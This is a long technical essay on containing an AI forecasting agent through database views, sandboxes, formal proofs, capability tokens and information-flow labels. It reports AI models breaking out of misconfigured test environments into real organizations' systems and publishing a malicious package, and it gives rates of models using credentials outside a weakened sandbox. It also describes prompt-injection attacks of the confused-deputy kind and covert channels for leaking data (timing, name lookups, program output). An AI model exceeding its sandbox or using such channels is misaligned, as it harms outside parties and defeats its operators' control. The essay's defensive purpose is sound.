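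Row-level rules are an alternative. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes them as rules on the table itself that determine which rows each user's queries may return or change. According to Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, the rules don't apply to superusers, roles with a special bypass right or, normally, the table's owner. An ordinary view reads the table with the view owner's rights, so if the same person owns both, the view may return rows that the rules were supposed to hide.

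An operator who cannot alter the database could add the row limits in a connector instead. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) compares the two approaches for databases that hold several customers' data. If a query bypasses the connector, it can read every customer's rows, because the connector's database account has no limits. If the limits are in the database, the same bypass produces an error.

Even correct limits can leak a little information. According to the PostgreSQL manual, a user may learn about hidden rows from a query's running time or from the database's plan for carrying it out. If such leaks are a concern, the manual says, "it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) found that two systems which search shared data first and apply access rules afterwards can fail to isolate the hidden data. Separate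 indexes prevented this, but left more indexes to manage. With a snapshot, the operator can leave the other companies' rows out of the predictor's copy entirely.

### The Tarn database and its audit

The investor's operator could combine these measures as follows:

1. The scheduled export on Sunday 29 November 2026 copies the whole filings database and sends it across the one-way link.
2. A program on the receiving side builds a smaller database that contains only Tarn's filings. The vendor cannot see which company the program selected.
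3. The predictor's role can read two views in that database. One gives the cash, debt and interest figures from each quarterly report, and the other gives the text and date of each official notice. The role owns nothing, and can execute only PostgreSQL's built-in functions that calculate or handle text.
4. The scaffold allows 20 queries per forecast. Each may run for five seconds and return 50 rows, the default limit in *SQL Query Engine*.
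5. The scaffold discards the database after the forecast.

The predictor can still find the $40 million in cash and calculate the $5.5 million shortfall. The budget limits it to 1,000 rows in total, but one row can contain the average of a million others, so a row limit can't replace views. The scaffold has to enforce the time limit itself, because a session can change PostgreSQL's own timeout setting.

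An auditor should connect as the predictor's role, since an administrator's account can do things that the role should be blocked from doing. The auditor should also test each limit with the others switched off, because an attempt to delete a row inside a read-only transaction fails whether or not the role has permission to delete.

| Part | Test | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | In a transaction that permits writing, try to add, change and delete rows and to create a temporary table | A permission error each time |
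| Functions | Have an administrator add a harmless new function, then call it as the role | A permission error |
| Views | Try to read the underlying tables, then search for a fictional company planted in the full copy | A permission error, then no results |
| Budget | Send a 21st query, one that matches 51 rows, and one that takes six seconds | A refusal, 50 rows, and a cancellation |
| Snapshot date | Search for a Tarn notice published on 30 November | No results |
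| One-way link | Export from a test server that nobody else uses, run several forecasts, and compare its last-scan times before and after | No change |

The function test detects when an operator has revoked the right to run existing functions but forgotten that everybody can run new ones. The last test relies on the timestamp that would otherwise expose the predictor. The auditor should also try to connect from the copy's machine to other computers, because one server's timestamps don't show connections to another server.

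If the operator keeps several companies' data in one copy of the database and relies on row-level rules to separate it, the auditor also has to list every role that can bypass those rules. Tenable's *Ensure Row Level Security (RLS) is configured correctly* includes this step in a security checklist, but notes that its automated scanner, Nessus, does not perform the check, so a clean scan is not evidence that the rules work.

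Reading the manual is not enough either, because it can be wrong. According to PostgreSQL's manual, read-only transactions could update sequences, the counters that databases use to number new rows, but Ishii (2017) tried this and got an error. That mistake was harmless because the database was stricter than documented, but the opposite mistake would allow writes that the auditor thought were blocked. The auditor should repeat the tests after every upgrade, since PostgreSQL's documentation warns that future versions may relax some of the restrictions on replicas.

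## Running the predictor's code without a network

The filings database can supply Tarn's cash balance, but the predictor still has to work out what that balance means for March. By running code, it can do exact arithmetic and fit a statistical model, such as one that relates cash and debt to default among a few thousand past companies.

Another use is simulation. Suppose Tarn's monthly outflow averages $5 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million from month to month. A short program can simulate the five and a half months to 15 March 10,000 times and count how often less than $18 million is left. Without a new loan, this happens in about 88% of the simulations. If the predictor gives the banks a 0.8 probability of lending, and a loan would be enough to cover the payment, the chance of a missed payment is

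0.2 × 0.88 ≈ 0.18

which is close to its answer of 0.2.

The predictor can do this calculation without contacting anyone. But it writes the program itself, perhaps under the influence of a document it has just retrieved, and a Python program can also delete files, read passwords and send email. Some programming languages can reject code with side effects before it runs, but ordinary Python can't, so the operator has to treat every program as untrusted and run it in a sandbox.

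### Layers of isolation

A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it must make a system call to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use a network. Most sandboxes either limit these calls or change what handles them.

The lightest option is to run the code as an ordinary process with few permissions and to cap its memory, processor time and the number of other processes it can start. The code still shares files and a kernel with the machine's other processes. A mistake in the permissions exposes whatever they were supposed to protect, and an error in the kernel could expose the whole machine.

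A container gives the code inside it a private view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connections, if any. Docker is the best-known container software. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel bug could expose the host machine and every other container on it.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a program that answers most system calls itself and passes only a small selection to the real kernel. Code that exploited an error in gVisor would gain only the narrow rights of the gVisor process, and would need another error in the real kernel to get much further. But programs that open many files run more slowly under gVisor, and a few programs don't run at all.

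A small virtual machine gives the code its own kernel and emulated hardware, so an error in that kernel exposes only the virtual machine, though an error in the software that creates the virtual machine could still expose the host. AWS's Firecracker keeps this software small by emulating only a few devices.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A program in this format can use only its own block of memory and the functions that a host program gives it, so it can't open a network connection unless the host provides a function for that. This separation depends on the runtime, which translates the program into processor instructions, and a bug in the runtime could expose the host's memory. If the host is the scaffold, that memory may contain the scaffold's passwords, so the runtime should run in a separate process. Python runs in WebAssembly, but some Python packages don't.

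Operators can combine these layers, but the layers add less protection when they share a component. Process limits and containers both rely on the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug could defeat both. Running the container inside a small virtual machine is stronger, because the code would have to get past the virtual machine's own kernel and then past the virtual machine software. Forecasting code opens few files and needs no network, so the virtual machine probably slows it only a little.

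### Errors in widely used code

The kernels and compilers under these layers still contain errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes research in which AI models reviewed source code and found previously unknown flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler and the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Not every such flaw weakens every sandbox, but many sandboxes depend on Linux.

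Models are also getting better at finding flaws. On a test with 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one and Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 15. Part of that improvement may come from memory, since newer models recognized many of the older bugs. On the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. Attackers can use such models too, so an operator should install updates to the kernel and the sandbox quickly.

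In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### How far proofs reach

A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error. The best-known example for isolation is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25 person-years including design and programming. At first the proof covered 7,500 lines of C code but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by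 Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the compiled kernel matches the C code and correctly enforces its access rules.

The seL4 project has also proved a result about information flow, but its *What the Proofs Assume* states that the result leaves out timing channels, so a program might still send a message by varying how quickly it runs. Faults may also remain in cache handling, handwritten assembly and boot code, which people have reviewed by hand. And the proofs assume that the hardware works as specified.

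AI has made this kind of work much faster. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor design, which their proof relies on.

Their theorem is close to what a predictor's operator needs. It implies that arbitrary programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. It also guarantees that an unverified program run through the sandbox command can modify only the files passed to it already open. But it doesn't establish noninterference, so one program might still leak data to another, and it doesn't guarantee that a program ever finishes. The operator would also need a kernel that runs Python and its packages, and xv6 is far simpler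 than Linux.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs, into exact specifications, then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a new proof.

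Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions it states. All of the proofs concern single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux, while most servers use other processors and much statistical software is multithreaded. The libraries do jobs such as decompressing data and decoding images, which would happen inside the sandbox, so the proofs can make it harder for a malicious file to take over the predictor's program but don't cover the sandbox itself.

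Somebody also has to choose the right property to prove. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that verification can't start until people have specified how the software should behave. In Anthropic's bug study, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rules.

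Even a correct proof of the right property applies only to the code it describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the software that a verified compression program ran on.

### Settings for one run

The operator can't verify Linux, but can decide exactly what each program receives. The investor's system could use these settings:

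| Setting | Value for the Tarn forecast | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A new virtual machine for each program, from a fixed image | Messages from earlier runs |
| Network | No network interface | Contact with other computers |
| Credentials | No passwords, keys or tokens | Use of the investor's accounts |
| Packages | Python and a dozen named packages, at fixed versions | Downloads, and results that change after an update |
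| Inputs | Read-only copies of the rows the predictor has retrieved | Changes to the evidence |
| Limits | 30 seconds, 2 GB of memory and 64 processes | Endless loops and overloaded machines |
| Output | At most 4,000 characters of plain text | Programs or documents that someone might open |
| Afterwards | Delete the virtual machine and its temporary files | Messages to later runs |

Leaving out the network interface is safer than blocking connections with a firewall, because firewall rules can contain mistakes. The scaffold should enforce the time limit itself, as it does for database queries. It should also fix the random seed so that an auditor can rerun the simulation and get the same 88%.

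If one program needs another's results, the scaffold can save them and supply them as a read-only input. This is less convenient than leaving files in place, but it puts everything that passes between the programs into the log.

These settings are slightly stricter than those Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends for cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox with no internet access and a single outside connection, to the service that runs the model. Anthropic keeps the keys for that service outside the sandbox. A predictor's code doesn't need that connection, because the predictor runs elsewhere and the scaffold delivers one finished program at a time.

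### Snapshot and discard

A coding agent has to keep some of its changes, so its operator can't discard them all. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system called Caper that decides which changes to keep after a command has run, based on its effects. Reading the command beforehand is often not enough. In the paper's example, the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because a separate file determines what it removes.

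Caper handles each command as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network and has limits on memory and processes.
2. It runs the command once, under a time limit, while recording its system calls and holding back its output.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of lasting file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files. In one case, 165 kilobytes became 3.4.
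4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and either allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and releases the output. If not, Caper deletes the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks under Caper and at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Each system attempted each task once, but such a large difference in harm rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

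A predictor can use a simpler version because its programs make no changes worth keeping. The scaffold can discard the environment after each run, so no model has to judge which file changes are acceptable. The report is still useful, because a cash projection that tries to open a network connection needs an explanation.

Discarding the environment reverses only the changes made inside it. Restoring a snapshot can't undo sending an email, for example, which is why Caper also disables the network. Wu and colleagues also have to trust the snapshot mechanism and the container's boundary.

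### Sandboxes with the wrong settings

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that some of its test environments had been online by mistake. It had told Claude models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The models used the open connection and did not have to break out of the test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months.

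In one incident, a model published a malicious package to the public Python package registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. This is a good reason to install packages before a run. A sandbox that fetches them during the run has a network connection and may also download someone else's malicious code.

Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A wider review of its recent internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

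An experiment that Anthropic reported in November 2026 shows how often models use such openings. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and counted how often each model used credentials or files that lay outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
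|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so these rates don't represent ordinary work. A predictor can always finish its task honestly by giving a less certain probability, which should make it less likely to exploit an opening in the sandbox. But even 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56. The low rate for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, is also hard to interpret because, more often than other recent Claude models, it voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The choice of model made a large difference in this test, but an operator can't rely on any of the five not to exploit an opening.

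It is much easier to check for openings before each run. A small test program can try to reach an outside server that the operator controls, look up a web address, find a planted password outside the sandbox, change an input file and read a file from the previous run. If any attempt succeeds, the scaffold should not start the predictor's program. Anthropic now recommends verifying the configuration before every test.

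It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts, rather than telling a model that it has no access. In the July incidents, models were falsely told they had no access, which encouraged them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

### What offline code can still affect

Without a network, the predictor's code can't email Tarn's banks, query a search engine or download anything. That removes most of the ways a program could influence the payment, provided the code really has no network access.

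A sandbox that blocks every other connection can still leak information through name lookup, which is easy to overlook. Before a program contacts a website, it normally asks another computer to translate the site's name into a numerical address. The request contains the name, and the computer that receives it may pass it on. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a script that was supposed to check a project's software packages read a file of passwords and then tried to reach three addresses through the port used for name lookup. All 16 attempts at each address failed because the container had no network.

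An operator who blocks only the public internet may leave internal services reachable, and these can be just as important to block. They include company databases, internal copies of software registries, and a service many cloud providers run that gives programs their machine's settings, sometimes including temporary passwords. Shared folders need the same attention because they can contain connection points to programs on the host.

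Files kept between runs could carry messages from one forecast to the next, as a database's caches can. Deleting the virtual machine prevents this only if no shared folder or temporary file store remains.

Running time can also carry a message. If the predictor searches the web, runs a program and then searches again, the search company can see the gap between the two queries. If it can measure the program's running time to a tenth of a second, a 30-second limit allows 300 durations, or about 8 bits per program. The scaffold can close this channel by releasing every result after exactly 30 seconds, but 20 programs would then take ten minutes. Most operators would probably accept the leak for an ordinary forecast.

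Programs on the same machine can also signal to each other through changes in its speed, as Lampson described. A virtual machine doesn't prevent this, and seL4's proofs don't cover it. An operator can rent a whole server to avoid sharing one with strangers. That would be excessive for public filings but may be worthwhile for a confidential loan offer.

The program's output is by far the largest channel, and the operator can't remove it without making the code useless. At eight bits per character, an output of 4,000 characters can carry 32,000 bits. The output goes only to the predictor and the log, but the predictor may then copy part of it into a web search. A loan's terms fit into a few characters, so a shorter output limit would help less than keeping the loan offer out of the program's inputs whenever the predictor can also search the web.

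## Granting permissions as capabilities

A sandbox doesn't stop a leak that combines two permitted calls, such as reading the loan offer and searching the web. Odersky and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a private file and sends it to a cloud-hosted model. Capabilities let an operator grant permission for only one resource and only part of a run.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

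Most operating systems decide whether a program can open a file by checking which account the program is running under. If the account has permission to read the file, so does every program running under it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting which permission it relies on. They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it.

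Ambient authority causes trouble when one program acts for two parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

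The compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had named, although neither of them should have been writing to that file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a way for programs to state which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

A predictor can become a confused deputy too, because it acts for the investor but reads text written by strangers. Suppose the filings tool runs under the investor's account, which also has access to a bank's confidential loan offer to Tarn. A stranger writes on a web page that the full figures are in "offers/tarn_loan". If the predictor passes that name to the tool, the tool will open the offer.

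### Tokens that both name and permit

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. In what people now call an object-capability system, a program can use only the resources whose tokens it holds. Under this system, Hardy's compiler would have held one token for the statistics file, and each user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user with no token for the billing file could not have directed output there. Likewise, a web page that mentions the loan offer can't give the predictor a token for it.

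Miller and colleagues describe two other useful features of these systems. First, a program can pass a token only to a program it can already reach. If no chain of tokens connects the predictor to an email program at the start, and nobody outside adds one, the predictor can't build one later. Second, an operator can make access revocable by handing out a token for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real resource. Once the operator switches off the forwarder, the token and any copies are useless.

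Some computer scientists regarded capabilities and access lists as two ways of recording the same table of permissions. Miller and colleagues replied that such a table shows who can access what at one moment, but not how permissions change or how a program selects which permission to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different. For a predictor's operator, the main practical difference is that access lists usually name accounts, while a capability token can be issued to a single run. Two forecasts running under the same account can therefore have different permissions.

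Capabilities don't rule out confused deputies. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still become one if it tries all its keys until one fits. A scaffold that searched through all its tokens to satisfy each request would bring back the original problem.

### What a list of permitted tools leaves unchecked

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audits three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools, not tokens. All three let a developer limit which tools a model can call, but by default none of them checks whether the particular values in a call are authorized.

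In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payments to an attacker's account. The tool was on the allowlist and the account number had the right format. In a related test of 27 models, when attacks presented the harmful action as part of the user's task, cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average and flagship models 19%.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a program that compares each call with values the operator set beforehand, such as the permitted accounts and the largest payment. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model with access to the reasons its earlier attempts had failed. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the limit didn't register as too large. A token for one account avoids some checking mistakes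 because the call no longer contains an account number to check, but the amount would still need a limit.

For a resource that the operator knows in advance, such as Tarn's filings, a fixed argument on an allowlist works about as well as a token. Tokens are more useful when permissions have to start or end during a run.

### Checking tokens before a program runs

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, checks an agent's use of tokens before its code runs:

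1. The agent writes a short program in the language Scala 3.
2. The compiler works out which tokens each function can use and records them in the function's type.
3. It compares each type with what the surrounding code permits. If they don't match, the agent gets an error message and nothing runs.
4. If every check succeeds, TACIT runs the program and returns the result.

A type ordinarily describes what goes into a function and what comes out, such as "text → number". TACIT's types add a set of tokens:

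text → number, using {search}

If the set is empty, the function is pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't send, save or print anything.

TACIT uses pure functions to protect confidential files. Their contents arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's code can work on them only by giving the wrapper a pure function. The result is wrapped too. In plain pseudocode, a program could check whether the bank is offering Tarn at least the $5.5 million it lacks:

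```
offer  = readProtected("tarn_loan_offer")
enough = offer.transform(text -> loanInMillions(text) >= 5.5)
```

The compiler accepts this because the function in the second line uses no tokens. It rejects the following program, whose function uses {search} where the wrapper requires {}:

```
offer = readProtected("tarn_loan_offer")
offer.transform(text -> search(text))
```

The program never starts, so the search company receives nothing. In the benchmark runs, the compiler likewise stopped an agent's code from printing a GitHub key.

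If the agent prints "enough", its model receives only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the answer through a separate channel. This protects the offer even from the company that hosts the model, but it also prevents the predictor from using the offer to decide what to do next. The predictor could still write a rule such as "0.05 if the loan is enough, otherwise 0.6" and have TACIT apply it inside the wrapper. The investor would get the forecast without the predictor learning which number it was. That works for a simple fact, but not for an offer full of unusual conditions. TACIT also lets a trusted local model read protected text, and wraps that model's replies.

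Tokens in TACIT expire at the end of a block of code. The following program gets a token for Tarn's filings, reads the cash balance and returns a number:

```
cash = withFilings("Tarn", filings -> filings.read("cash"))
```

The compiler accepts it. A program might instead try to keep the token by returning a function that reads the filings later:

```
later = withFilings("Tarn", filings ->
            (() -> filings.read("cash")))
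later()
```

The returned function would have the type "using {filings}", but that token exists only inside the block. No type outside can refer to it, so the compiler rejects the program.

An agent could bypass these checks if it could disguise a value's type, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in a restricted mode that forbids unchecked type conversions and reflection. Reflection is a feature that lets a program inspect itself as it runs. Error messages could also reveal secrets, so TACIT turns errors into ordinary values that can stay in the wrapper.

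TACIT still enforces some limits only while the program runs. For example, it stops the code when it tries to access a file outside its permitted folder. In the published examples, the agent's code also names the websites for which it requests a token, but a predictor's operator should choose those websites beforehand.

### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of passwords, database records and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. Two models each attempted all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper. A trial counted as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

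| Model | Safe with wrapper | Safe without wrapper | Tasks completed with wrapper | Tasks completed without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks. Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11, eight of them after a malicious request from the user. Sonnet's lower completion rate without the wrapper may be an artefact of the test, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

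A run of 131 trials without a leak is, by itself, compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%. The type system is stronger evidence because it applies the same rule to untested programs. The trials mainly show that the implementation follows the rule and that models can work under it.

The restrictions did little harm to performance on two standard benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models wrote typed programs instead of making ordinary tool calls. Their success rates rose by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, which Odersky and colleagues attribute to clearer data formats and helpful compiler errors. The compiler sent back at most 8% of these programs for another attempt, and one or two retries were usually enough. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, which is five fewer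 problems solved.

None of these tests involved forecasting. A forecaster often needs Python's statistical packages, and an operator using TACIT would have to provide them as separate tools or find Scala replacements. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of code, and each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more.

### What the type checks exclude

Odersky and colleagues list three problems that TACIT does not address:

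- **Timing and termination.** A pure function can still reveal something about protected text through how long it runs.
- **External commands.** If the agent's code starts another program, the compiler can't check what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.
- **Wrong answers.** A program can use every token correctly and still miscalculate Tarn's cash.

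The Python environment is an external program in this sense, so a predictor that uses it still needs the virtual machine without a network.

### Tracking data with labels

TACIT checks what code can do, while CaMeL, the 2025 defence whose retry loop can leak information, tracks data as a program runs. TACIT uses the standard Scala compiler, but CaMeL needs its own interpreter for a limited form of Python. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL can no longer track a secret once its text enters a model's context.

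They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures. Across two models and 1,926 attack trials, one attack succeeded against each system by the benchmark's measure. In TACIT's case, the system had quoted a hotel review that happened to mention the attacker's hotel. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' task completion as comparable, but CaMeL did better in six of the eight comparisons. Its largest lead was on office tasks with o4-mini, where it completed 81.4% and TACIT completed 52.9%. TACIT did far better on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 64.3% to CaMeL's 1.4%.

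CaMeL belongs to a family of methods that attach information-flow labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how these labels work in FIDES, a Microsoft system. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. When the system combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If the investor and a bank may read the loan offer, and the investor and a colleague may read a private note, then only the investor may read a summary of both. FIDES does not send data to anyone who isn't on that data's list, so it would not send the search company a query based on the loan offer.

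FIDES uses integrity labels, which record whether data came from a trusted source, and can refuse an important action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, both CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the tool calls. A second model without tools reads the text instead. In FIDES, the planning model can limit the second model's reply to a yes or no, so a malicious article can influence the plan by at most one bit per question. This suits a narrow question, such as whether an article reports a loan, but a forecaster often has to read an article to discover which question to ask next.

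Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose labelling every tool with what it can read or write, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Someone has to assign these labels, but a fixed rule could then stop private data from entering any tool that sends information out. The researchers tested the idea in a formal model and planned to build a working version.

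FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn something from the order of tool calls, and that their model leaves out timing. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might read a secret. That would severely limit an office assistant that has to read an email before replying to it. A predictor could follow the rule much more easily, because it can finish its web searches before it opens the loan offer.

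### Ending a permission during a run

This order works only if the predictor's permission to search really ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws tokens from coding agents when they finish a phase of a task. Unlike TACIT, it works with ordinary tool calls. The agent receives handles, which are references to permissions that PORTICO stores elsewhere. When a phase ends, PORTICO removes that phase's handles from the agent's list of options and refuses any later attempt to use them.

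Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Agents or test scripts tried ten times to reuse an expired permission. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version permitted them all. The test is small and the mechanism simple, but the result shows that a list fixed for the whole run would let an agent keep using permissions after they should have expired.

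A trusted event, such as a successful software test, has to end each phase. The agent can't reopen a phase by explaining why it needs more time. Withdrawing a handle doesn't stop a call already under way, so a predictor's scaffold should wait for all searches to finish before it opens the loan offer.

### A capability set for the Tarn forecast

Suppose the investor runs the predictor on a private server, so that no outside company sees what the model reads. For the Tarn forecast, the scaffold could issue the following tokens.

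| Token | What the predictor can do with it | Limit | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | Read the two views of Tarn's filings in the offline copy | 20 queries | After the forecast |
| Search | Send a query to one search service | 10 queries | Before the offer opens |
| Page | Open one page that a search returned | One use per token, 20 pages in all | Before the offer opens |
| Calculate | Run a Python program in a new virtual machine without a network | 20 programs of 30 seconds each | After the forecast |
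| Offer | Read the bank's confidential loan offer | One document | After the forecast |
| Answer | Give the scaffold a number from 0 to 1 | One use | After use |

There is no token for email, the investor's notes, other companies' filings or the scaffold's log.

The run has two phases:

1. The scaffold hands out every token except Offer. The predictor reads the filings and searches the web as before.
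2. When the predictor asks to move on or has used up its searches, the scaffold withdraws Search and all the Page tokens. Once the last request has finished, it hands out Offer. The predictor reads the terms, runs any further calculations and submits its answer.

During the second phase, the predictor has no token for contacting outsiders, so it can't send the loan's terms to a search company or publisher. The scaffold should also discard the predictor's context after the run, or the predictor could start its next forecast with the terms still in memory.

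Page tokens improve on a rule about web addresses. The search tool gives the predictor each page's title, an extract and a handle such as "page 7". The scaffold keeps the address, so the predictor can't change it or add data to it. The predictor can still convey information through its choice of pages, but only information it had before it saw which pages were on offer.

A handle is only text, so the predictor could copy it into a search query. Miller and colleagues note that capabilities made of plain text can be sent anywhere data can. The scaffold should therefore accept a handle only from the run that received it, so that a copy is useless to anyone else.

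If an outside company hosts the model, letting the model read the offer would reveal it to that company. To avoid this, the operator could replace the Offer token with a TACIT-style wrapper and have the predictor write a rule for the forecast, or give the offer to a local model.

The two-phase design can make predictions somewhat less accurate. If the offer mentions a third lender, the predictor can't search for that lender's name. The investor can start another run with the name in the question, but then a person has decided to reveal it.

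## Limiting what read requests reveal to other people

In the two-phase run, the predictor can't tell a search company the terms of the bank's loan offer, but it can still send the company ten queries about Tarn. A system has to specify what it wants to retrieve, so a read request is also a message to whoever runs the source. It may also reach people who read the source's logs and customers who see statistics based on those logs.

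### How a burst of reads could reach Tarn's banks

Suppose that investors' systems read Tarn's filings in a vendor's live database instead of an offline copy. The vendor normally gets 20 requests a day for those filings. On Monday 8 March 2027, a week before the interest is due, 60 investors each run a forecast, and each run makes ten requests. The effects could spread like this:

1. The database logs 600 requests on top of the usual 20.
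2. The vendor's software compares each company's traffic with its recent average, and Tarn comes top of a list of companies attracting unusual interest.
3. A client sees the list, or hears about it from one of the vendor's salespeople.
4. The client works at one of the two banks and persuades colleagues to postpone the loan until after 15 March.
5. Without the loan, Tarn probably can't pay.

Each system sent less than 2% of that day's requests, and none of them changed a filing. An operator who checked only one system's log would find ten harmless reads.

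Vendors' staff sometimes look at customers' usage data. Carrier Management (2013) reported that Bloomberg, whose terminals are widely used on Wall Street, had let its journalists see when customers last logged in and how often they looked up broad categories such as bonds. Because the categories were broad, the journalists wouldn't have learned about interest in a single company. A reporter asked Goldman Sachs whether one of its partners still worked there, and mentioned that the partner hadn't logged in for some time. The bank complained, and Bloomberg restricted the journalists' access. *Wall Street traders are freaked by Bloomberg message leak* (Sanati, 2013) reported that traders shrugged off the news about usage data and worried more about private messages that had ended up online.

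Bloomberg's clients can see how much interest its users are showing in a single company. *It Depends on Where You Search* (Ben-Rephael, Da and Israelsen, 2015) explains that Bloomberg counts how often users search for news about a stock and read articles about it, compares these counts with the previous 30 days for the same stock, and provides the resulting scores. Screenshots in *Data Appendix to "It Depends on Where You Search"* (Ben-Rephael, Da and Israelsen, 2017) show that a client can look up a score on a terminal in real time. Because each stock is compared with its own past, a small company like Tarn would need few extra readers to stand out.

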